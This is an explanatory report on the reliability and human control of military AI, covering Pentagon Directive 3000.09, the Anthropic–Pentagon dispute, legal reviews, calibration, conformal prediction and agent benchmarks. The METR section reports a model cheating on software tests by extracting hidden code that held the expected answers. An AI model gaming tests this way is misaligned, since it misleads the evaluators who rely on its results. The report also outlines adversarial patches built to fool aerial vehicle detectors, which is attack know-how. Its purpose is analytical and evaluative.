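The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Testing must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as anticipated against opponents who adapt and stays within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. If it cannot stay within those limits, it must break off the attack or request more operator input. Operators must also have a display they can understand, feedback on the system's status, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

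These demands cover much of what the drone team wrote down for itself, including limits on where and when the system may work. The directive also incorporates the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, two of which, "reliable" and "governable", directly concern reliability and control. "Reliable" means that an AI capability has explicit, well-defined uses and that people test its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life. The principle sets no pass mark for these tests. "Governable" means that the capability fulfils its intended function, that it can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and that people can switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. Detecting unintended consequences is the hardest of these for a learned model. For example, the drone program cannot detect that an operator has taken "military" to mean "lawful target".

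Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again from three before fielding. The U.S. Department of Defense exempts four groups of systems:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected;
- weapons that defend bases, ships and other crewed platforms against fast or massed attacks, under an operator's supervision and only against objects such as missiles;
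- weapons that defend deployed drones in the same supervised way;
- weapons that apply certain non-lethal means, such as jamming, to equipment.

The second exemption fits the earlier argument for deciding in advance when an interceptor may fire.

A modified weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets differ so substantially that the earlier approval no longer covers them. This rule is sensible for a missile that gets a new guidance program every ten years, but if a team retrains a model every week, someone has to decide each time whether the difference is substantial, and the directive provides no way to measure that.

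### Software that only recommends a target

The directive probably would not cover the drone program, because it excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons, even if a label on a screen leads to a strike a minute later. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also wants the definitions updated. Members of a House committee have proposed guidelines for AI that recommends or materially influences decisions to use force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

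A wider definition would close a gap, because the two-label fault causes harm through a person rather than a weapon. But requiring six senior signatures for every program that influences a strike might include weather forecasting programs. The House wording is narrower because it names target development, weapon selection and engagement recommendations.

Outsiders cannot easily check how the Pentagon applies the present rule. According to DefenseScoop (2026), a trade publication, the department has said little about which weapons have gone through review. Congress requires an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029. It has since added provisions on legal reviews and on waivers in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

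### Testing that cannot be complete

The Defense Department's February 2025 guidebook for testers states that comprehensive testing of AI-enabled systems is no longer feasible. A learned model's output can change abruptly between two test points, and a system that takes in video has far more possible inputs than anyone could test.

Testers of an AI system must therefore choose a sample and justify their choice. Directive 3000.09 requires the armed services to keep monitoring a weapon after fielding, to tell when a change in its design or surroundings calls for new tests. Neither the guidebook nor the directive quantifies "sufficient confidence".

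The directive instructs the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee, as a research priority, the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons. This is the one place where it mentions numbers, and it does not specify the thresholds.

### Human judgement without a human in the loop

American policy requires "appropriate" human judgement over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve each attack. According to the Congressional Research Service, a commander can meet the requirement through prior control, by assessing the surroundings and deciding to deploy a weapon that then selects its own targets. The requirement may be demanding if the commander knows the area and the weapon well, but the word "appropriate" leaves much open to interpretation.

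The version of American targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 foresees AI initiating actions while people monitor it. The Pentagon says publicly that a human remains in the loop, but a person who only monitors is on the loop. The doctrine and the Pentagon's position are consistent if the actions AI initiates stop short of an attack, such as moving a drone to get a better picture, and a person still approves the strike. "In the loop" is the wrong description if those actions include the strike itself.

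The Pentagon has required a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to the safety-critical functions of software since 8 September 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Developers must also treat AI-generated code as unverified and keep a record of the models they used. In this respect, the department's rules are stricter for an AI that edits a weapon's software than for an autonomous weapon that chooses a target. The difference is partly practical, because a missile battery can't wait until the next day for a review, as a programmer usually can.

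Congress may make the requirements for weapons more specific. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026. The bill would require that autonomous weapons can be supervised, interrupted and manually controlled, that their controllers have adequate monitoring data, and that the data and logic behind each target selection are recorded. It would also set up a register of failures and near misses, and ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The text draws largely on a bill by Senators Coons and Reed. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), published by Coons, would also make it policy to use autonomy as much as practicable. The House version is less specific and defers more to the Pentagon, and Liang considered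 it uncertain whether the Senate text would pass Congress.

These provisions would give operators more of the information and means of intervention that control requires. They would not give them more time.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Reliability was one of the issues in a public dispute in early 2026 between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In July 2025 the Pentagon had awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. It later asked the companies to allow use of their models for "all lawful purposes". According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic was reportedly willing to adapt its usage policies but refused to allow use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

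Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted that autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence, but objected that "today, frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". The Pentagon held that a supplier should not limit the armed forces' lawful uses of a product. The June memorandum later extended this position to the whole national security enterprise. It also required contracts or other means to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system the forces depend on without government approval.

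On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, then directed his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts on 9 March. A district court granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March, and an appeals court denied Anthropic's motion for a stay on 8 April. The Congressional Research Service describes that denial as undoing the injunction. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* mentions that by October Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear its challenge.

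The Pentagon has a reasonable argument about control. If a supplier can switch off a system in the middle of a mission, the commander has lost some control to someone outside the chain of command. Elected governments also have a better claim than companies to decide how a country fights. But requiring that use be lawful doesn't settle how reliable a system must be, because Congress has passed no law on the reliability of the department's AI models, and Directive 3000.09 sets no numerical standard for it.

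Amodei's judgement has some weight because his company knows its models well and risked a large contract by refusing. But he gave no failure rate and named no task, and his judgement concerned the models of February 2026. The department was not publicly known to be using Claude or any other frontier model in an autonomous weapon, so the two sides were arguing about a possible use. A test could not settle the argument until somebody specified the weapon, the conditions and the acceptable error rate.

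### What officials reported about compliance

For a report dated 14 October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, surveyed ten officials responsible for ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Some of the projects identify targets automatically. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four officials told the GAO that their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's "responsible AI" tenets, which date from 2021. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The director of the review pointed out that the tenets come from a memo and do not have the force of a department instruction.

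Ten answers are too few to estimate a rate for 300 projects, and some of the ten projects were at an early stage. But they show that a principle can be in a policy for years without being written into a particular system's requirements. The office that helps teams apply the tenets had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. As of April, 29 of the 64 actions in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were incomplete, according to UA.News' *GAO*, which relies on Defense News reporting.

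### Britain, NATO and the talks in Geneva

Other governments also define human control with adjectives such as "appropriate". The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, compares several of these definitions. Britain's Joint Service Publication 936, a Ministry of Defence directive on AI from November 2024, calls for "appropriate human oversight". The wider British policy refers to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's principles require appropriate judgement and care, as well as clear human responsibility.

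On reliability, the British policy requires AI systems to perform within acceptable limits and requires regular review of those limits, but each programme must work out what is acceptable. In 2026, Britain debated whether to relax human selection of targets. The policy's present wording might not prevent this, since officials could argue that setting limits beforehand is the appropriate human involvement in some contexts. "Meaningful human control" is a stronger phrase, but its meaning is also disputed, as philosophers' attempts to define it show.

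At the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva in September 2025, 42 states, not including Australia, issued a joint statement in favour of meaningful human control. The talks are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a text. In November 2026, a conference of the members set a two-year mandate to develop an instrument, but left open whether it would be legally binding. Even a binding text might keep the word "meaningful" or "appropriate", because vague words are easier for many governments to accept.

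The Hague Convention of 1907 set an exact limit for drifting mines, which had to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them no longer controlled them. A time limit is easy to state and test, and a treaty on autonomous weapons could set similar limits on duration or area without defining human judgement. An error rate would be harder to set, because governments would have to agree on whose pictures, weather and targets to use in testing.

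### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires the protocol's parties to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews when the armed services acquire or modify autonomous weapons. The lawyers must consider all applicable law, especially the law of war.

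A lawyer can review an ordinary shell by reading its design and firing results, but the legality of a weapon that uses a learned model depends on how often the model confuses civilians with fighters, and under what conditions. The legal review is therefore only as reliable as the test data. Retraining can also change whether the weapon is lawful. A lawyer who approved a drone's model in June would have had no evidence about a version retrained in September.

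In autumn 2026 the Pentagon decided to speed up reviews of counter-drone weapons, according to the St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, apparently a reprint of the department's announcement. Under the policy, lawyers should generally finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information. The armed services will not repeat a safety review of the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Officials must treat delay as an operational risk and give written reasons for any refusal. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that the department later issued a corrected version, so some details may have changed.

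Ten days may be enough to read a complete file, and delay does harm a base under drone attack. But a reviewer who must justify a refusal in writing, with a deadline approaching, may accept a thin set of tests as complete. The rule against repeated reviews saves effort on unchanged equipment, but for AI it depends on somebody recognising which software updates are material.

### Civil rules

The European Union's AI Act excludes systems used solely for military purposes, but sets out the three demands more systematically than the military rules. For "high-risk" systems, Article 9 requires risk management throughout the system's life. Providers must consider the system's intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, and test it against metrics and thresholds they set beforehand. Article 14 requires that people can understand the system's limits, resist automation bias, override its output and stop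 it. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and robustness, and providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use.

The Act leaves the thresholds to providers and technical standards. An amending law has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, The National Law Review reported in July 2026. Cars and aircraft mostly fall under their own safety laws, which the EU can adapt to take account of these articles.

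Aviation is the main field with a numerical safety target, about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. The established software standard, DO-178C, supports this target with rules about how engineers work, and requires them to trace code back to written requirements. Nobody can trace a neural network's parameters this way. In 2024, the EU's aviation regulator published guidance for machine-learning systems that assist people or work in a team with them. The guidance replaces some of the tracing with requirements on data and training. It covers models trained before use and excludes those that keep learning in flight. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been working on a joint standard for the same problem.

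For road vehicles, ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions. It classifies each hazard partly by whether the driver could still avoid the harm, and sets numerical targets for random hardware faults. ISO 21448 covers harm from a car that works as designed but whose design is inadequate, which comes close to a rule about validity. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies both ideas to AI. Under it, developers derive safety requirements for the learned component from those of the whole vehicle. The document gives no universal error rate for recognising a pedestrian.

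| Rule | How people must specify intended behaviour | What human control it requires | How people must show reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Well-defined uses; limits on time and area that match the commander's intentions | "Appropriate" judgement and clear ways to switch functions off; no approval of each attack | Realistic tests that give "sufficient confidence"; no number |
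| June 2026 memorandum | Performance "as required", with no method for writing the requirements | Ability to monitor and correct; respect for the chain of command | Testing and validation by methods still to come; no number |
| British defence policy | Criteria for design and deployment | Involvement appropriate to the context | Performance within "acceptable" limits; no general number |
| EU AI Act | Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse | People able to understand, override and stop the system | Tests against thresholds set beforehand; declared accuracy |
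| Civil aviation | Requirements that engineers can trace to code; data requirements for learned parts | For learned parts, mainly assistance to people or teamwork with them | About one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours |
| Road-vehicle standards | Analysis of hazards from faults and from inadequate design | Varies with the level of automation | Numbers for random hardware faults; none for learned parts |

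### Should each programme set its own threshold?

A single error limit for all military AI would be a poor rule. An error rate of 1 in 1,000 may be far too high for labeling ambulances but acceptable for sorting maintenance records. An interceptor's failure to fire can kill a ship's crew, so a strict limit on false alarms might cause more deaths than it prevented. The unit used to measure errors also matters, since one system makes a decision per vehicle and another runs for months. Commanders in different regions also face different conditions. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes a letter in which the leaders of the Pentagon's new drone project gave this as a reason to let each region choose its own mix of systems.

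A programme that sets its own pass mark, however, can choose one that its system already meets. Suppose two teams each report a test with no false "military" labels, one on 100 civilian vehicles and the other on 10,000. Both could tell a commander that they have sufficient confidence. By the rule of three, though, the upper bounds on their error rates are 3 per cent and 0.03 per cent. On a road with 2,000 civilian vehicles a day, the first result is compatible with up to 60 false labels a day and the second with fewer than one.

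The same letter promises that the Pentagon will use competitions, exercises and combat performance to decide which systems to buy in quantity. Combat performance is valuable evidence because the conditions are real and the enemy adapts. But it arrives only after errors have caused harm, and a unit may never learn that a vehicle it destroyed belonged to an aid agency. Judging systems by combat performance also rewards hits, which are easier to count than civilians wrongly attacked. A programme that relied on combat results without setting an error limit in advance could end up treating whatever error rate occurred as acceptable.

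It would be better to let thresholds differ between programmes but require them all to take the same form. Before testing, each programme would state what counts as a failure, the highest acceptable failure rate and its unit, the operating conditions and the level of statistical confidence. Someone with no stake in fielding the system would approve these figures and check the results. Article 9 of the EU Act already requires thresholds to be set in advance, but the provider often decides whether it has met them. In the United States, the Pentagon's operational test office could check the results, but Liang reports that the department's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

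The defence act for 2026 offers another possible route, according to LawAI, a research organisation. It requires the department to create a standard framework for assessing its AI models. The framework could make results comparable between programmes even if it set no limits. The minimum thresholds mentioned in Directive 3000.09 could then serve as a floor for each type of weapon. The directive makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for setting these thresholds. Because the under secretary is also responsible for developing the technology, an independent tester would still need to check whether the thresholds were high enough.

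## Laboratory tests of how reliable AI predictions are

An independent tester who checks a threshold also has to check what the underlying score measures. "95 per cent" can mean the share of vehicles a program labels correctly, the share of military vehicles it finds, or the share of its "military" labels that are right. The same program can score 95 per cent on the first two measures and 16 per cent on the third.

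### Scoring a label

Testers sort a program's answers into a table called a confusion matrix. Suppose 10,000 vehicles pass under a drone, 100 of them military. The program finds 95 per cent of the military vehicles, which is its sensitivity or recall, and labels 95 per cent of the civilian ones correctly, which is its specificity.

| | Labelled "military" | Labelled "civilian" |
|---|---|---|
| 100 military vehicles | 95 correct alarms | 5 misses |
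| 9,900 civilian vehicles | 495 false alarms | 9,405 correct labels |

The program raises 590 alarms, of which 95 are right. The share of alarms that are right is called precision:

95 / (95 + 495) ≈ 16 per cent

Precision is this low because civilian vehicles outnumber military ones by 99 to 1, so a small error rate on civilian traffic produces more alarms than all the military vehicles do. A laboratory that tested the same program on 5,000 vehicles of each sort would measure a precision of 95 per cent. Specificity would have to rise to about 99 per cent for half the alarms on the road to be correct.

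The team can get fewer false alarms by requiring more confidence before the program labels a vehicle "military", but the program will then miss more military vehicles. If sensitivity fell to 80 per cent and specificity rose to 99.5 per cent, about 62 per cent of alarms would be right and the program would miss 20 military vehicles. Developers often summarise performance with one number, the F1 score, which gives precision and recall equal weight. The Department of Defense warns that few commanders would weight them equally. A program that finds every military vehicle but is wrong in half its alarms has the same F1 score as one that is never wrong in its alarms but misses half the military vehicles. In its guidebook, the department therefore asks testers to find out from a system's users which error matters more to them, and to check that developers trained the model accordingly.

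### What a confidence of 90 per cent is worth

The team applies the threshold to the program's confidence figures, so it also needs to know whether those figures are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the program is right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, testers group the answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group.

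Suppose the program gives 100 labels a confidence of 90 per cent and gets 80 of them right. It gives another 100 a confidence of 60 per cent and gets 65 right. The gaps are 10 and 5 percentage points, and each group holds half of the labels:

ECE = 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.075

The ECE depends on how the testers group the labels. If they put all 200 into one group, the average confidence is 75 per cent, the accuracy is 72.5 per cent, and the ECE falls to 0.025, because overconfidence in one half partly cancels underconfidence in the other.

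A well-calibrated program can still be useless. If 1 per cent of the vehicles on a road are military, a program that gave every vehicle a 1 per cent chance of being military would be perfectly calibrated but would identify none of them. Testers therefore also measure discrimination, the ability to give right answers more confidence than wrong ones. A common measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, reflects both calibration and discrimination, and lower scores are better.

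In 2017 Chuan Guo and colleagues reported that modern neural networks were often poorly calibrated, with more confidence in their predictions than their accuracy justified. They recommended a correction called temperature scaling, in which developers divide the network's raw scores by a single number before converting them into confidences. They choose that number using data they held back from training. For example, a network with a score of 4 for "military" and 0 for "civilian" reports 98 per cent confidence in "military", and dividing the scores by 2 lowers this to 88 per cent. The correction suits only data similar to the held-back data. In 2019 Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues found that even after such corrections, calibration worsened as test data became less like the training data.

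### Confidence in words

An image classifier calculates its confidence from its scores. A language model can also state a confidence when asked, but *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) points out that this statement is just more generated text. The model has learned how people express confidence, which is different from how often its answers are right.

Language models, on average, overstate how likely they are to be right. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered test of eleven models on six sets of questions. The models' average confidence was 88 per cent, but they were right 79 per cent of the time. They were underconfident on easy science questions and badly overconfident on hard ones. In one test, they guessed a person's age at death and estimated the chance that the guess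 was within a year of the truth. Their average estimate was 34 per cent, when the true figure was about 10 per cent. Models built for step-by-step reasoning were much better calibrated on the life-expectancy questions, with an average expected calibration error of 0.037, against 0.150 for ordinary chat models.

Those models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones vary a great deal. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 private multiple-choice questions to 15 models, some of which nobody could answer without having been at a particular place on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and reporting chance-level confidence. One of the five, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 although it was among the newest. ffrench-Constant and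 colleagues conclude that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but this is weakly supported because the top two Brier scores are equal to three decimal places. Their human volunteer illustrates the difference between accuracy and calibration better. The volunteer was right 12 percentage points less often than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview but still had a Brier score of 0.105, by being more realistic about which answers were doubtful.

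The most recent test, in August 2026, used much harder questions. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometry that it estimated it had at least an even chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. The mathematicians removed 13 unsuitable problems. The model gave the remaining 87 an average probability of 62 per cent and settled 9 of them, or 10 per cent.

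| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The ECE is 0.513, about seven times that of the invented drone labels. Part of this error comes from the design, because the model kept only problems that it rated at 50 per cent or more, which favoured overestimates over underestimates. Settling nine open conjectures is still remarkable, and a model can be very capable but judge its own chances poorly. The order of the probabilities was also informative, with an AUROC of 0.714.

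Models may already contain some of the missing information about their accuracy. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers could read a well-calibrated estimate of accuracy from a model's internal numbers, but this estimate was almost unrelated to the confidence expressed in the model's answers. Adjusting the internal numbers brought the two closer together. Customers who can use a model only through its maker's interface cannot read or adjust these numbers.

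### Passing doubtful cases to a person

A program whose confidence discriminates well between right and wrong answers can abstain, passing its doubtful cases to a person. Suppose it labels 1,000 vehicles and gets 50 wrong, and the team sends the 100 least confident labels to an analyst. If these contain 35 of the errors, the remaining 900 contain 15, and their error rate falls from 5 per cent to 1.7. If confidence is unrelated to accuracy, the analyst does the same amount of work, but the 100 labels will contain only about 5 errors and the other 900 will still be wrong about 5 per cent of the time.

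A system that abstains when it is unsure needs to rank its answers well more than it needs calibrated probabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's probabilities were far too high, but mathematicians who tried only the 17 problems it rated at 75 per cent or more would have found four solutions. That is a success rate of 24 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for the other problems, though both rates are rough because there were only nine successes in all. The same ranking would be a poor safeguard for vehicle labels, because 13 of the 17 answers that met the threshold were still wrong.

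ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite AbstentionBench, a 2025 set of unanswerable questions, which showed that training models to reason can make them worse at declining to answer. Declining to answer helps only if the analyst does better on the hard cases than the program did, which depends on the image and on how people respond to a stated confidence.

### Conformal prediction

The drone team could choose its cut-off for doubtful cases by trial and error. Conformal prediction chooses it by a rule that comes with a mathematical guarantee, whatever the model. Instead of one label, the program returns a set of labels. To include the right label at least 95 per cent of the time, the team proceeds as follows:

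1. It collects 999 vehicles that the model was not trained on and whose right labels it knows.
2. It gives each a score of 1 minus the model's confidence in the right label, so that a high score means a bad miss.
3. It sorts the scores and takes the 950th smallest as the limit. Suppose this is 0.8.
4. For each new vehicle, the program returns every label whose score would be no higher than 0.8, which means every label with a confidence of at least 20 per cent.

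A vehicle that the AI scores as 93 per cent "military" and 7 per cent "civilian" gets one label, while a vehicle scored at 70 and 30 per cent gets both labels and goes to an analyst.

In general, for n known cases and a tolerated error rate α, the limit is the k-th smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. The guarantee is

P(the set contains the right label) ≥ 1 − α

The proof assumes only exchangeability, which means that the known cases and the new one are equally probable in any order. Random draws from the same traffic satisfy this. The new vehicle's score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 950 in 1,000 chance of being among the 950 smallest. The proof holds even if the model is bad, though a bad model returns both labels most of the time.

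The guarantee holds only on average, over all vehicles and all the samples of 999 the team might have drawn. Suppose the program returns both labels for 600 vehicles out of 1,000 and one label for the other 400, of which 50 are wrong. The sets contain the right label 95 per cent of the time, as guaranteed, but when an operator sees a single label, it is wrong 12.5 per cent of the time. Military vehicles make up 1 per cent of the traffic, so the program could also get every one of them wrong and still meet the guarantee.

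The team can fix this by calculating a separate limit for each label, if it has enough examples. To include "ambulance" for all but 1 in 10,000 ambulances, it needs at least 9,999 known ambulances. With fewer, k is larger than n and the only safe option is to include "ambulance" in every set. The 9,999 examples are fewer than the 30,000 error-free trials required under the rule of three, but the guarantee is also weaker because it holds only on average over possible samples.

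Exchangeability fails when the traffic changes. If the team collected its 999 vehicles in July, the guarantee no longer holds once snow falls or the enemy starts using camouflage.

### Camouflage and painted roofs

In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) at TNO, a Dutch institute that works for the armed forces, measured how camouflage affects an object detector. They trained it on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle, none of them camouflaged. Its mean average precision, a score out of 100 for how accurately it identifies and locates vehicles, was 86.6 on 190 photographs of seven of those types without camouflage. The score fell to 56.8 on 303 photographs from the web that showed the same seven types under branches, nets or a special covering called multi-spectral camouflage.

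Most of the pictures show the vehicle from the ground and close up, so a person can easily see that something is there. The detector struggled to tell one armoured vehicle from another once leaves hid the outline. A drone at 2,500 metres would use coarser labels but have far fewer pixels per vehicle, so these figures can't show how much accuracy it would lose.

Stein and colleagues also tried a remedy, using image-editing AI to add camouflage to the training photographs. With one picture in four altered, the best version scored 69.9 on camouflaged vehicles, with no loss on uncamouflaged ones. Putting black bars across the training pictures instead raised the score to 62.6, so nearly half of the gain came from practice with partly hidden vehicles. But the editing program had not learned what multi-spectral camouflage looks like, and its pictures lowered the average score on that type from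 75.4 to 70.9, although results varied by several points between runs. When the researchers gave the program 14 real examples to learn from and used more of its pictures in training, the score on multi-spectral camouflage rose to 79.8, but the overall score fell back to 64.9. Whoever trains the detector has to guess which camouflage the enemy will use, and preparing for one type can reduce accuracy on another. The test set is small, and the results come from a single detector.

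An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that a computer has designed to mislead a detector. Unlike camouflage, which hides a vehicle from people as well as machines, a patch may only look to a person like an odd picture on a roof. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) cites work from 2018 on deceiving aerial detectors and a 2020 defence conference paper on patches as camouflage. *ARMOR* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the attacker optimises the pattern on a computer against pictures of cars, prints it and fixes it to the roof of a real car so that a camera above the street no longer detects that car.

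The result of such a test depends heavily on what the testers let the attacker know. *ARMOR* evaluates defences against attacks designed with knowledge of the defence, because these are the hardest to stop. A defence that stops only adversarial patches made by people unaware of it may fail soon after attackers learn about it.

### Twenty steps in a row

An agent that reads a week of labels, looks up records and drafts a summary takes many steps, and one bad step can spoil the result. If each of 20 steps succeeds 99 per cent of the time, and the failures are independent, the whole task succeeds with probability

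0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

An agent with a 99 per cent chance of getting each step right would complete 100 steps without error 37 per cent of the time. To complete 20 steps 99 per cent of the time, it would need a success rate of about 99.95 per cent at each step. Real agents can notice and undo mistakes. An agent with the 99 per cent rate that repaired half its errors would complete the 20 steps 90 per cent of the time. Errors can also make later errors more likely, for instance when an agent misreads a date and bases the rest of its work on it.

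METR, an American research group, measures how long a task can be before agents fail too often. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its researchers time human experts on more than a hundred software tasks, run each AI agent several times on every task, and fit a curve that relates the chance of success to the time a person needs. The "50 per cent time horizon" is the task length at which the curve passes through 50 per cent. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, it was 2 hours 17 minutes. At 80 per cent success it was only 25 minutes, according to METR figures that a forum user, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, passed on. (A later and larger set of tasks puts GPT-5's first figure nearer to three hours.)

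Requiring an 80 per cent success rate instead of 50 per cent cut the length of task the AI could complete by a factor of more than five. Extending the same curve to 99 per cent gives about half a minute. METR does not publish a 99 per cent horizon, because an accurate one would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort it. The half-minute figure therefore only indicates how steeply task length falls as the required success rate rises.

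On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and varied on the rest, so a 50 per cent horizon doesn't mean that each task has an even chance of success. This matters for safety because a team that can identify in advance the tasks an agent always fails can keep the agent away from them, but it can't tell in advance when the agent will fail at a task with varying results.

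The measurements have become less certain as models have improved. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66. METR regards anything above 16 hours as unreliable, and only 5 of its 228 tasks are that long. METR (2026) also found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same set-up, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* explains that the model's horizon ranges from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how the testers treat such runs. METR trusts neither figure. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026),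 again describes capabilities as rising fast and becoming harder to measure.

All these tasks are also tidier than ordinary work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), a critical commentary, uses data on OpenAI's own use of its models to argue that the length of real tasks completed at 80 per cent success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would suggest. Such company data have weaknesses, since staff choose which tasks to hand over, but they point in the same direction as METR's findings about messy tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other fields, including self-driving, with less robust data. It found similar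 growth but very different absolute lengths, so the horizon for a vehicle or a weapon cannot be inferred from the one for software.

### The same task five times

METR's horizon combines how hard a task is with how steadily an agent performs it. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to measure steadiness separately. They took four properties from safety engineering and defined twelve measures for them:

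- consistency: whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action in the same order, and cost about the same;
- robustness: whether the agent copes with faulty tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions;
- predictability: calibration, discrimination and the Brier score;
- safety: how often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm results.

Researchers tested agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web searches and work with files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where an agent can change bookings and pay refunds. Each agent attempted each task five times with settings meant to remove deliberate randomness, then again with reworded instructions, altered formats and tools that failed in a fifth of calls.

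Over two years of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little, moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Most recovered well from broken tools, yet several did much worse when someone rephrased the request, the opposite of what one would expect from a person. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

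Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Anthropic's models, but discrimination did not keep pace. Supervisors need agents to discriminate well if they rely on them to flag their own failures. On GAIA, discrimination stagnated or got worse, so newer agents could estimate how many tasks they would fail but not which ones. On τ-bench, withholding the least confident answers worked no better for most agents than withholding answers at random.

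The consistency score needs careful reading. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs at a task, its score for that task is

(2p − 1)²

Five successes in five runs give a consistency score of 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because the score is designed to exclude how capable the agent is. An agent that used to fail a task every time and now succeeds three times in five has become more capable, but its score has fallen from 1 to 0.04. Consistency may therefore have stayed flat partly because models can now do some tasks that they used to fail, but not every time. Three successes in five are still a problem for a user who has to rely on the next run.

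Rabanser and colleagues used only two sets of tasks, with one set-up for each, and relied on a language model to judge rule breaches. They also discarded 24 of the 50 τ-bench airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them. The agents' calibration looked better on the remaining 26, since a wrong answer key makes a confident, correct agent look overconfident.

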